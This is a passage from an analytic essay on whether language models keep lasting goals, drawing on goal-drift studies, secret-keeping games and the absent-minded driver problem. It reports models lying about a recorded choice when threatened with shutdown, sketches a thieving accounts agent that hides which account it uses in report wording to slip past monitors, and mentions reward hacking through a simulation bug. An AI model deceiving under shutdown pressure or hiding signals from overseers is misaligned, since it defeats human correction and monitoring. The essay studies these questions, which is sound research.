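One agent might steal because its context casts it as a thief, and another because its training rewarded theft. The two could behave identically in a single conversation, but if a developer removes the text that suggested theft, the first should stop and the second may continue. The first agent's goal also disappears when a new conversation starts, whereas the second agent's may return. Whether the two agents behave the same therefore depends on which conversations are compared.

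### Goal drift in a simulated stock market

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (AIES 2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in an agent that managed shares for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt gave the agent one of two goals, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one of these goals. At every step, which represented three months of trading, the agent received new prices and used software tools to buy and sell.

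In one experiment, the agent received news articles and emails over 30 steps that pushed it towards the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that its competitors were doing better, or that a pension fund needed higher returns. None of them contained a direct order to change its goal. Once the agent began to drift, it also received articles praising its new strategy.

The main score compares the agent's purchases with those in a baseline run without pressure:

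$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the same share in the test run. If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the worst.

The researchers tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Although Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the more capable models, they drifted most from the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. Adding a reminder that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in every model. The most persuasive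 messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers had trained the models to show.

In a harder experiment, the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary goal for 2 to 64 steps, notice when the fund had met a target, and then return to minimising emissions for 10 steps. The agent now had to sell its old stocks as well as buy different ones, so the researchers added a second score, which measured how much more of the portfolio was still in the wrong stocks at the end than in the baseline.

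GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some of which contained about 90,000 tokens before the switch. The researchers describe its performance as nearly perfect over more than 100,000 tokens, which is a fair description of its purchases but not of its sales. After the longest temporary phase, with pressure added, it kept most of the stocks it should have sold (a score of 0.72 for failing to sell).

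At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the assigned goal, while GPT-4o mini usually named a different or mixed one. In general, models that drifted more in their actions also misstated the goal more often.

### What caused the drift

Arike and colleagues tested whether a long conversation weakens a goal simply by putting more text between the instruction and the present step. They replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone was not the main cause.

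They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and tool calls with sentences of random characters. An agent that only copied the pattern would produce more gibberish and fail to trade. Models failed more often as the number of these examples grew, and those that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to fail most. The researchers treat this as only suggestive evidence that models drift by imitating their own earlier behaviour, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

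In another test, they erased the conversation at the end of the temporary phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Agents with a long history then drifted no more than agents with a short one. The history had caused the extra drift, and deleting it helped because the agents then had only a clear instruction to follow. Under the argument from statelessness, by contrast, a lack of memory is a threat to lasting goals.

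### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the stock-market experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B. They measured the agent's current holdings instead of its purchases over the whole run, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a score of 0. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps of pressure. The prompt was more explicit than in the original study, which may have helped, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same conditions.

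The newer models did worse when they continued a run in which another model had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues had each one take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps of drift and continue for 10 more, with the system prompt still specifying profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally went on drifting. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that write out their reasoning before acting usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to pursuing profit.

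This is roughly what one would expect from the odds in the profit example, since 30 steps of contrary behaviour are strong evidence about the character. But an ideal predictor would make the same prediction every time it was given the same text, whereas the models differed greatly. A record's influence must therefore depend on training as well as on the record itself.

In one experiment, an agent maximised profit for 15 steps, and researchers then edited the system prompt so that it appeared to have told the agent to minimise emissions from the start. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although no instruction in the text now told them to. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. Messages in the last 10 steps also urged the agents towards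 profit, so their past behaviour may not have been the only cause. Even so, a goal implied by an agent's past actions could outweigh one stated explicitly in the system prompt.

Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency department, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under such pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. They also could not predict drift from how reliably a model put the system prompt above a user's contrary request. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test but badly on several of the other tests.

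### Rules that conflict with training

The values developers train into a model also influence how long a stated goal lasts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Under one rule, the agent was to skip a security check to save time. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule, worded at first like tips from a colleague and in the most severe cases like notices from auditors.

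With such comments in favour of security, GPT-5 mini broke the time-saving rule increasingly often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured saving time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave up rules against privacy more readily than rules that protected it, though Grok Code Fast 1 tended to drift away from privacy. The researchers tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, and checked compliance by searching the code for set phrases. Their results still suggest that a model follows an instruction for longer when it matches values held in the weights (see "Goals held in the weights").

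### Remembering an instruction and following it

Drift also occurs when nobody argues against the goal. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models kept following users' requirements over long conversations. Even with a single requirement set in the first turn, accuracy declined steadily, by up to 12%, though it was still fairly high at turn 50. The models struggled more when users added requirements one at a time. *Push Your Agent* (2026) found that even strong commercial agents have trouble continuing until they reach a large target set by the user, such as a number of items to process.

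Models follow some types of instruction more reliably than others, but studies disagree about which. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), models increasingly broke prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, but mostly kept doing what the rules required. Each required phrase a model adds becomes an example for it to copy later, whereas avoiding a bullet point leaves no visible trace. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found instead that models almost always obeyed prohibitions such as "never use a comma" and were more likely to leave out a required closing phrase. The two results could both be right, because the second study tested single replies, where a ban applies to every token and a closing phrase only at the end, while the first tested rules over many turns.

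*Omission Constraints Decay* attributes most of the loss to attention. An instruction has to compete with all the later text for a limited total, because the shares that attention gives to different tokens must add up to 1. Suppose an instruction token scores 10 and every other token scores 0. Its share among $n$ other tokens is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n}$$

With 1,000 other tokens, this is about 96%, and with 100,000 it is about 18%. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to raise the score, so the decline is not inevitable. Arike and colleagues found that a long stretch of one repeated token did little harm. This seems to conflict with the explanation above, but a repeated token is easy to ignore, while pages of relevant emails and trades may draw attention away from the instruction.

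Losing track of an instruction cannot explain every failure. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes DriftBench, a benchmark that measures how often models accurately restate a requirement while breaking it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also separates remembering a requirement from acting on it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and rarely recovered, but these breakdowns showed no clear link to the context filling up.

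A goal can remain unchanged in the text while the model's behaviour moves away from it. The architecture does not fix how much influence a sentence will have a thousand steps later. That depends on the surrounding text, the model's training and even layout. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, a format that made the instructions stand out raised compliance by 13% to 21% when the prompt included long news articles.

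## Choices that are never written down

Later forward passes can still read a written instruction even if it has lost its influence over the model, but they have no record to read of a choice that the model claims to have made and never wrote down. Shanahan and colleagues give an example from twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. The chatbot agrees and answers every question, and when the user gives up, it says the object was a teapot, which fits all its answers. The user then regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot says the object was a watering can, which also fits.

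Someone who had thought of a teapot would name it both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot in this position does not pick an object at the start. It produces answers consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. They think the problem is easy to fix, because the chatbot could record an object in a monologue that the user doesn't see, or in encoded form in the visible conversation.

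### When the choice happens

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested when such a choice happens in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models received a list of ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The answers they later revealed ranged across the ten options. Yet the text up to and including "DONE" is the same in every run, so the network's state at that point is the same too. If one run later reveals option 3 and another reveals option 7, the difference arose after "DONE", when the software drew the token for the answer.

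The models almost always stuck to a secret choice once it was in the context. When the instructions said the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov had the software draw a choice and added it to the conversation, later answers matched it about 99% of the time. When asked why they had chosen an option, the models gave reasons for whichever one the software had drawn.

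Shkolnikov uses these results to question a March 2026 study by Luo and colleagues. Luo's team interrupted a guessing game at different turns, asked the model for its secret, and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the models had no secret, and almost none when the secret was written in the text. If a model generates a new answer each time it is asked, it had no earlier belief that could drift.

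In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues used a simple sum to look for hidden choices. A model that has a number between 1 and 10 in mind, and answers honestly, will say "yes" to that number and "no" to the other nine. However likely each number is, the probabilities of a "yes" must therefore add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the user asks about } i) = 1$$

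Each of 17 models was asked about each number in 200 separate conversations. For 11 of the models, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers added up to 0.05 or less, because the models answered "no" to almost everything. Honest players with a number in mind could not have produced such a low sum. A sum close to 1 is harder to interpret, since a model with no number in mind would also reach 1 if it said "yes" at random a tenth of the time.

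### A theorem about secrets

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli and colleagues formalize the problem as a theorem about tasks in which a host privately chooses a secret $s$ and then answers every message by a fixed rule $R$. In Hangman, the secret is a word, and the rule gives the positions of each guessed letter. The theorem concerns hosts whose reply at turn $t$ depends only on the public conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the player's new message, $x_t$.

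A good host should have two properties. Its replies should be consistent, meaning that a single secret $s$ explains all of them:

$$y_t = R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t) \quad \text{for every turn } t$$

The host should also keep the public conversation consistent with at least one word besides the real one until the clues leave only one possible word. Baldelli and colleagues call this public underdetermination and argue that no host of this kind can guarantee both properties.

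Suppose the board shows three blanks followed by "NET", which fits both "planet" and "magnet", and the player asks for a P. If the secret is "planet", the host must put a P in the first space. If it is "magnet", the host must answer that there is no P. But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so a host whose replies depend only on that conversation will give each reply with the same probability whichever word is the secret. Such a host can answer correctly every time for one word, or some of the time for each, but not every time for both.

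Baldelli and colleagues apply the theorem to reasoning models too, if the software deletes their private reasoning after each reply. They played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". On the next turn, the user guessed A. Gemini was now reasoning from the word "JUNGLE" and replied that there was no A. Unlike the models that wrote only "DONE", Gemini had written down its choice, but that text was apparently no longer in the context by the next turn.

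### Forking the conversation

Regenerating a reply compares two continuations of one conversation, and Baldelli and colleagues turned this comparison into a systematic test. A program played the guesser for four turns, and the researchers then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. They tested five candidates this way, the revealed secret and four others that also fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the other four.

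Besides Hangman, the tests included a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed, first as a plain chatbot and then with all its private reasoning kept in the context.

| Model | Hangman, plain | Hangman, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, plain | Diagnosis, reasoning kept |
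|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Both conditions used the same weights, so the Hangman results are strong evidence that the plain models lacked a record, not the ability to play. The timing of the fork made little difference, since the plain version of GPT-OSS 120B passed between 8% and 18% of its games whether they were forked after two, four, six or eight turns.

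A record is not always enough. In the diagnosis task, Qwen3 32B tended to give the illness away, which no amount of memory would prevent. The contents of the record also matter. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve information from the conversation, passed at most 14% of Hangman games because the secret never appeared in the public conversation. When the software had the model rewrite a private page of notes after every turn, the pass rate rose to between 76% and 100%.

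The fork test can also show when a model denies a choice it made. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, had models play twenty questions in a format that required every reply to name the selected object in a separate field. In ordinary games, no model denied every candidate. When the models were told they would be shut down if they lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every candidate in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. Those denials contradicted the choice recorded in the text, whereas a plain chatbot that answers "no" to every candidate in Hangman also gives false answers but has no chosen word to conceal.

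Contradictions in a single conversation are weaker evidence than forks. In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and GPT-4o mini after about 41. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a stored object. But reminding GPT-4o of its object at every step and giving it the correct rankings of all the objects only raised the share of games it finished without a contradiction from 13.5% to 27.5%. Most of the failures must have had some other cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons themselves.

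### Improvising a five-digit number

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) used the game Bulls and Cows to measure how soon it becomes apparent that the host has no secret. The host is supposed to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place, with a plus sign, and how many are in the secret number but in a different place, with a minus sign. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

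The first digit cannot be zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers. A computer can check all of them after every reply and list those that still fit. If the list is empty, the host's replies contradict each other.

Kocakir and Ugurdag first simulated a host that ignored the history and gave a reply that was plausible for the latest guess alone. It had contradicted itself by the second turn in 12% of games, by the fifth in 79% and by the seventh in all of them. A host that took the history into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. Improvising gets harder because each reply rules out many numbers. With an honest host, the list of possible numbers typically shrinks to 3,864 after one guess, about 54 after three and one after five, by which point almost any reply a host makes up will be wrong.

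In each of five games played on November 26, 2026, ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of OpenAI's chatbot, said it had picked a number and later contradicted itself. The first contradiction in each game came between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six replies ruled out every number except 73685, but when the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT scored it +2. When the player gave up, ChatGPT named a number in four of the games, and each number contradicted most of the replies it had given. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten the number.

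Five games on one account are a small sample. A host with a real number in mind could also score guesses incorrectly, so the contradictions alone don't prove that there was no number. Until the first contradiction, ChatGPT's replies had narrowed the list of possible numbers at about the same rate as an honest host's, so a player who wasn't checking every reply by computer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

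### Matching an honest host without a commitment

A host without a number can avoid contradictions if it checks the record well enough. In another of the ChatGPT games, three numbers still fitted the replies after the third turn, and the player guessed one of them. The correct reply was +5, +2−3 or +1−2, depending on which number was the secret. ChatGPT replied +1−3, which fitted none of them. A "superposition host", as Kocakir and Ugurdag call it, would have drawn one of the three numbers at random, given the reply for that number, and then forgotten the draw.

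An honest host that picked its number at random before the game would also give each of those replies with a probability of one third. The two hosts' probabilities match at every turn, so any given game is as likely with one host as with the other. This is an instance of Kuhn's theorem, with the list of earlier replies replacing a plan. In simulations of 300 games per host, the player needed an average of 5.92 guesses against each.

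The superposition host still has no number until its replies leave only one possible. An honest host is committed in the sense that it fixes one number before the first guess, and that number determines its reply to any guess the player might make. If the player went back three turns and guessed differently, the honest host would still have the same number, while the superposition host might end up with another. Forking or regenerating can reveal this difference because it compares games that share a beginning, which a single finished game cannot do.

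The difference matters when the host has something to gain. Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated an "evil" host that always gave the reply that left the most possible numbers remaining. It never contradicted itself, yet the average game lasted 8.37 guesses, 41% longer than with an honest host.

One proposed way to rule this out is to have a server outside the model draw the number, combine it with a long random string, and publish a short code computed from both. Nobody can work out the number from the code, and the server cannot find another number that produces the same code. At the end, the server reveals the number and the string, and the player checks that they produce the published code.

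A test by Huang and colleagues shows that a model can succeed without committing to a choice in advance. The test used a mind-reading trick in which the player thinks of four numbers, duplicates them, moves them around, sets one aside and discards the others until one is left. If the player follows the steps, the last number always equals the one set aside. Most models gave two numbers that didn't match, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials. The model's earlier replies, such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers", were part of a fixed script, so R1 must have picked its numbers after reading all the steps and then worked through the trick in one go.

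### A word that the weights always supply

The proof of the Hangman theorem assumes that the same public conversation could have occurred whether the secret word was "planet" or "magnet". The following argument, which is not in the work of Baldelli and colleagues or of Kocakir and Ugurdag, shows how much depends on that assumption.

Imagine a model whose weights always derive the word "planet" from a request to host a game of Hangman. At every turn, the network reads the opening message $x_1$, derives the word again, and applies the rule to it:

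$$y_t = R(c(x_1), H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $c(x_1)$ is the word that the weights derive from the opening message. That message is part of the public conversation, so the replies depend on nothing private. The replies are consistent because they all fit "planet". The player still cannot be sure of the secret, because three blanks followed by "NET" could also be "magnet". This host therefore has both properties that the theorem treats as incompatible, without ever having written the word down.

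The proof does not apply to this host because the case in which the secret is "magnet" never arises. It does apply when the opening message leaves the choice open, so that at least two words could each turn out to be the secret:

$$0 < P(s \mid x_1) < 1$$

Baldelli and colleagues could reply that their tasks require the host to choose a secret, and that a host with only one possible word hasn't chosen anything. On that reading, the theorem correctly shows that a host without private memory cannot keep a secret that might have been different after the same opening message. It leaves open whether such a host can keep any other kind of secret.

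The word could vary between games. The weights could map "Let's play Hangman" to "planet" and "Shall we play Hangman?" to "violin", and the choice would look random to players. The model would still name the same word each time the user regenerated the reply, and it would pass the fork test. Passing that test is therefore evidence that the word is fixed, but not that the model has stored it.

This kind of secret is less secure than one drawn at random, because anyone with access to the same model could send the same opening message in a new conversation and ask for the word.

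### Arbitrary choices that models repeat

Language models repeat many choices that seem arbitrary. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each and always in a new conversation. When asked only to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Some models also have stable favourites of their own. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, although most models prefer apple. In *Forty Questions* (2026), Parikh retested 14 models a few weeks to three months later, and their favourite answers were the same for 89% of the questions. The models had no memory of the earlier conversations, so the repeated choices must have come from their weights.

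Baldelli and colleagues found similar favourites in Hangman, where GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B "python". They note that the secret would be the same every time if the prompt never changed and the software always chose the most probable token. But to play consistently, a model must also answer every question about letters according to its chosen word, which GPT-OSS 120B rarely did as a plain chatbot. Its most common failure was to confirm other candidate words as well as the one it had revealed.

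One model in the number game came closer. Huang and colleagues ran an August 2024 version of GPT-4o at a very low temperature, which makes the model favour the most probable tokens. Asked whether its number was 7, it said "yes" in about 90% of conversations. It said "yes" to 6 in 8.5%, and almost never to any other number. A model whose secret number was always 7 would answer in nearly the same way.

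Researchers can also deliberately train a model to keep a secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to play a version of Taboo, in which each model gives hints about one secret word but never states it, even when the user guesses correctly. The word was also left out of the training examples. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a search for the secret words in 21 such models, each with its own word, such as "gold" or "book". The researchers looked only at activations on the formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, and picked out clusters that appeared after the training but not before. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by its similarity to each cluster. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one cluster.

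The secret word was in neither the instructions nor the conversation. These models therefore resemble the host that always derives "planet", and they seem to represent the word again at the start of each reply.

### Goals settled by chance

The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose that chance settled a goal $G$ earlier in a conversation, in the sense that the model could have ended up with a different goal after the same opening text. Let $H$ be the text that a later forward pass receives, and let $B$ be the behaviour that follows. With the weights fixed,

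$$P(B \mid H, G) = P(B \mid H)$$

Once we know the text, also knowing the model's earlier goal does not help us predict its behaviour. Such a goal can last only if it affected the text and that effect is still there. The key-value cache does not change this, because the software computes it from the same text.

Every random draw selects a token, so a choice made by chance always appears in the text when it happens, though it may appear in private reasoning. If the software later removes that text, the choice is lost, as seems to have happened to Gemini's "GALAXY". Some products now keep private reasoning between turns (see "Memory that outlasts a conversation"), so a model in those products could keep to a choice that the user never sees.

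Training might leave an agent that manages a company's accounts with a tendency to steal. The agent could take money from the payroll account or the travel account, with nothing in the weights or the text favouring either one. Until the software samples a token that points to one of the accounts, there is no fact about which one the agent will use. If the agent transfers money from the travel account, the log records the transfer, and later passes can continue with the same account. If someone deletes the log, the next choice of account is open again. The tendency to steal doesn't depend on the log, because the weights can produce it at every step whether or not the text mentions it (see "Goals held in the weights").

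A person monitoring the text may not notice the trace of a choice. The agent could begin its reports with "First" to mark the travel account and with "To start with" to mark the payroll account. This works only if the weights connect each phrase with the same account every time. A program that reworded the reports would erase the mark without anyone knowing it was there.

The weights produce some goals most of the time, but not always. Suppose a goal leaves no trace in the text, and each step independently produces it with probability $q$. The chance that ten steps in a row all serve that goal is $q^{10}$, which is about 0.1% if $q$ is 0.5, 35% if it is 0.9, and 90% if it is 0.99. In practice, actions usually leave some trace, which makes the goal more stable, as it did for the imitator that picked fruit.

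A goal that the weights reliably produce can also appear in conversations that have no contact. Two copies of Claude Fable 5, each asked to name a fruit, would very probably both say mango. If the choice depended on chance, the two copies would have to pass a message to coordinate.

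## Goals held in the weights

Two copies of a model can both name mango without communicating because they have the same weights. Premise 3 of the argument against lasting goals was that the weights do not change in use and so record nothing that happens. This is true of ordinary use, so a conversation can neither add a goal to the weights nor weaken one that training put there.

The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, even though the text differs. Suppose training has left a travel assistant with a tendency to steer people towards trains. On Monday it warns a customer in Lyon about flight delays, and on Friday it tells a customer in Osaka that the airport is a long way out. Neither conversation affects the other, and deleting both would not remove the tendency. The goal is dispositional, like the sleeping student's wish to finish her thesis.

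A sceptic might accept this and still doubt that a system could pursue a goal over several steps without remembering the earlier ones. Game theorists have studied this problem using the example of a man who must pursue a goal but can't remember the steps he has already taken.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home along a highway. He needs to leave at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart, and at each one he will not remember whether he has already passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out notes and other memory aids.

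Whatever he decides in the bar has to apply at both exits. If he always leaves the highway he gets 0, and if he never leaves it he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random each time he comes to an exit. If he continues with probability $p$, he takes the first exit with probability $1-p$, gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

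$$0 \cdot (1-p) + 4 \cdot p(1-p) + 1 \cdot p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope of this curve is $4 - 6p$, which is zero when $p = 2/3$. He therefore does best by continuing two times out of three, which is worth $8/3 - 4/3 = 4/3$.

| What he does at each exit | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
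| Continues with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| Remembers, and leaves at the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Because he forgets, the driver loses two-thirds of the payoff he could have had, and he gets home on only two nights in nine. But he still has the goal of getting home. His preferences are the same at both exits, and they explain why he continues with probability 2/3 rather than some other probability.

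A sign reading "Exit 2" would let the driver get the full payoff of 4, even if he still remembered nothing. The text in a language model's context usually serves the same purpose, because it shows what the model has done so far. The model is in the driver's position only when that text is missing or misleading.

Piccione and Rubinstein mention another interpretation, from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision-maker could be an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times, all following one simple set of instructions. On this reading nobody forgets anything, because a different person arrives at each exit. The forward passes of a language model are much like these members. They all use the same weights, and the software's random choice of tokens can serve the same purpose as the driver's coin.

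The driver can do worse if he reconsiders his plan on the road. Suppose he decided in the bar never to leave the highway. When he comes to an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now is worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from his plan. The better plan, continuing with probability 2/3, has the same problem. A driver who follows it reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If he uses that belief to choose a new probability of continuing at this exit and any later one, the formula Piccione and Rubinstein derive gives 1/3. A driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would have an expected payoff of only 1.

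Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox, because the driver wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road do differ, but that a careful analysis reveals no inconsistency. The two sides disagree about how the driver should reason from his preferences, but on both views those preferences last the whole journey.

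A language model has only the preferences that training gave it, so the case for lasting goals in the weights depends on what training does.

### Why predicting text may not produce goals

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict existing text. For each token, the training software calculates a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

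The AI safety writer porby argues in a 2023 *FAQ* that this process tends to produce "goal agnosticism". A goal-agnostic system must have no preferences about the outside world that hold for every input, and a random sample of its behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable agent that resists correction.

Porby explains the definition with two imaginary machines and a switch that determines which one runs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The combined machine meets the first requirement because it has no preference that holds in both positions of the switch, but it fails the second. The text in a language model's context works like a switch with an enormous number of positions, very few of which would turn on anything like DevilBot.

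The main argument is that training reduces how much preferences leak from one context into another. A model trained only on one chess player's games could acquire a preference for winning at chess. But suppose the training text also contains games by a player of antichess, a variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If a preference for giving away the queen leaks into an ordinary game, the model predicts the wrong moves, the loss goes up and training weakens the leak. In antichess, the same preference improves the predictions, so training strengthens it there. The model ends up with preferences that depend on which game it is predicting.

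Real training text also includes recipes, family quarrels, computer programs and logs from physical experiments. Each new kind of source leaves fewer preferences that all of them share, and porby thinks the chance of such training producing an unconditional preference is effectively zero. As an exception, porby accepts that a model trained on all humans might acquire a preference that every human writer shares, and would then not be strictly goal-agnostic, but isn't worried by values that everyone endorses. The desire to stay alive is a more troubling candidate, because most human authors have it and a model that accounts for this will predict them better. Porby's argument still implies that the desire would belong to the people the model predicts and would be absent when it predicts an experiment log.

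A predictor might also come to want its predictions to succeed. It could then steer a text towards passages that are easy to predict. Suppose a story is equally likely to continue with "rain" or "snow", and the passages that follow "snow" are more predictable. An honest predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. A predictor that raised "snow" to 0.8 in the hope of an easier next page would have an average loss of

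$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.8 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.2 = 0.92$$

A model trained to predict existing text would gain nothing by biasing one prediction to make later ones easier, because the next word comes from that text whatever the model predicts. The bias would only make the current prediction worse, so training would remove it. Porby contrasts this with a system rewarded for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode. If its early outputs affected what came later, that system could gain by sacrificing one prediction to make many others easier.

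A sceptic's appeal to goal agnosticism depends on how the model was trained, not on its lack of memory. A leaked preference for antichess would raise the predictor's loss even if engineers gave it a perfect memory. If they trained a stateless network with a different objective, its statelessness would not stop it from acquiring goals.

### What later training can change

Porby allows that later training may weaken goal agnosticism. Turning a predictor into a helpful assistant may build in the assistant's values so firmly that they appear without being prompted. Porby suspected in 2023 that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had moved only slightly in this direction. Users could still find prompts that made the models abandon the assistant's values, so those values depended at least partly on the prompt.

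Reinforcement learning worries porby more, especially when the reward is distant and sparse. In this kind of training, a model tries things and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. In one example, a simulated two-legged figure gets 100 points for reaching a line 100 units away and nothing otherwise. It might learn to walk there, to flop along like a fish, or to exploit a software bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. If training also rewards human-like movement at every step, far fewer solutions will score well. A sparse reward constrains the system's internal goals as little as it constrains how the figure moves. Training with sparse rewards used to fail most of the time, but porby points out that it succeeds more often when it starts from an already capable model.

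Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Scientist AI*. They say that a model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed with respect to that text, but developers can easily make it goal-directed through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it. They compare the model to a program that sorts items into classes. The program has no preference among the classes if it learns from the observed frequencies, but it acquires one if its designers count mistakes about one class double.

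Their organisation, LawZero, is building a system meant to understand the world without having goals. During training, no information about the consequences of a prediction may influence the weights, a condition they call consequence invariance. This condition excludes standard reinforcement learning and is hard to satisfy when predictions affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, for example, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. LawZero proposes asking only hypothetical questions in training, such as how likely the run would be if the system gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such answers accurately is an open problem. If a system without goals takes this much care to build, companies that reward their models for finishing tasks are probably not producing one by default.

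### Selection for usefulness

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues against lasting drives in AI systems, based on how developers select them. Drexler substantially revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*.

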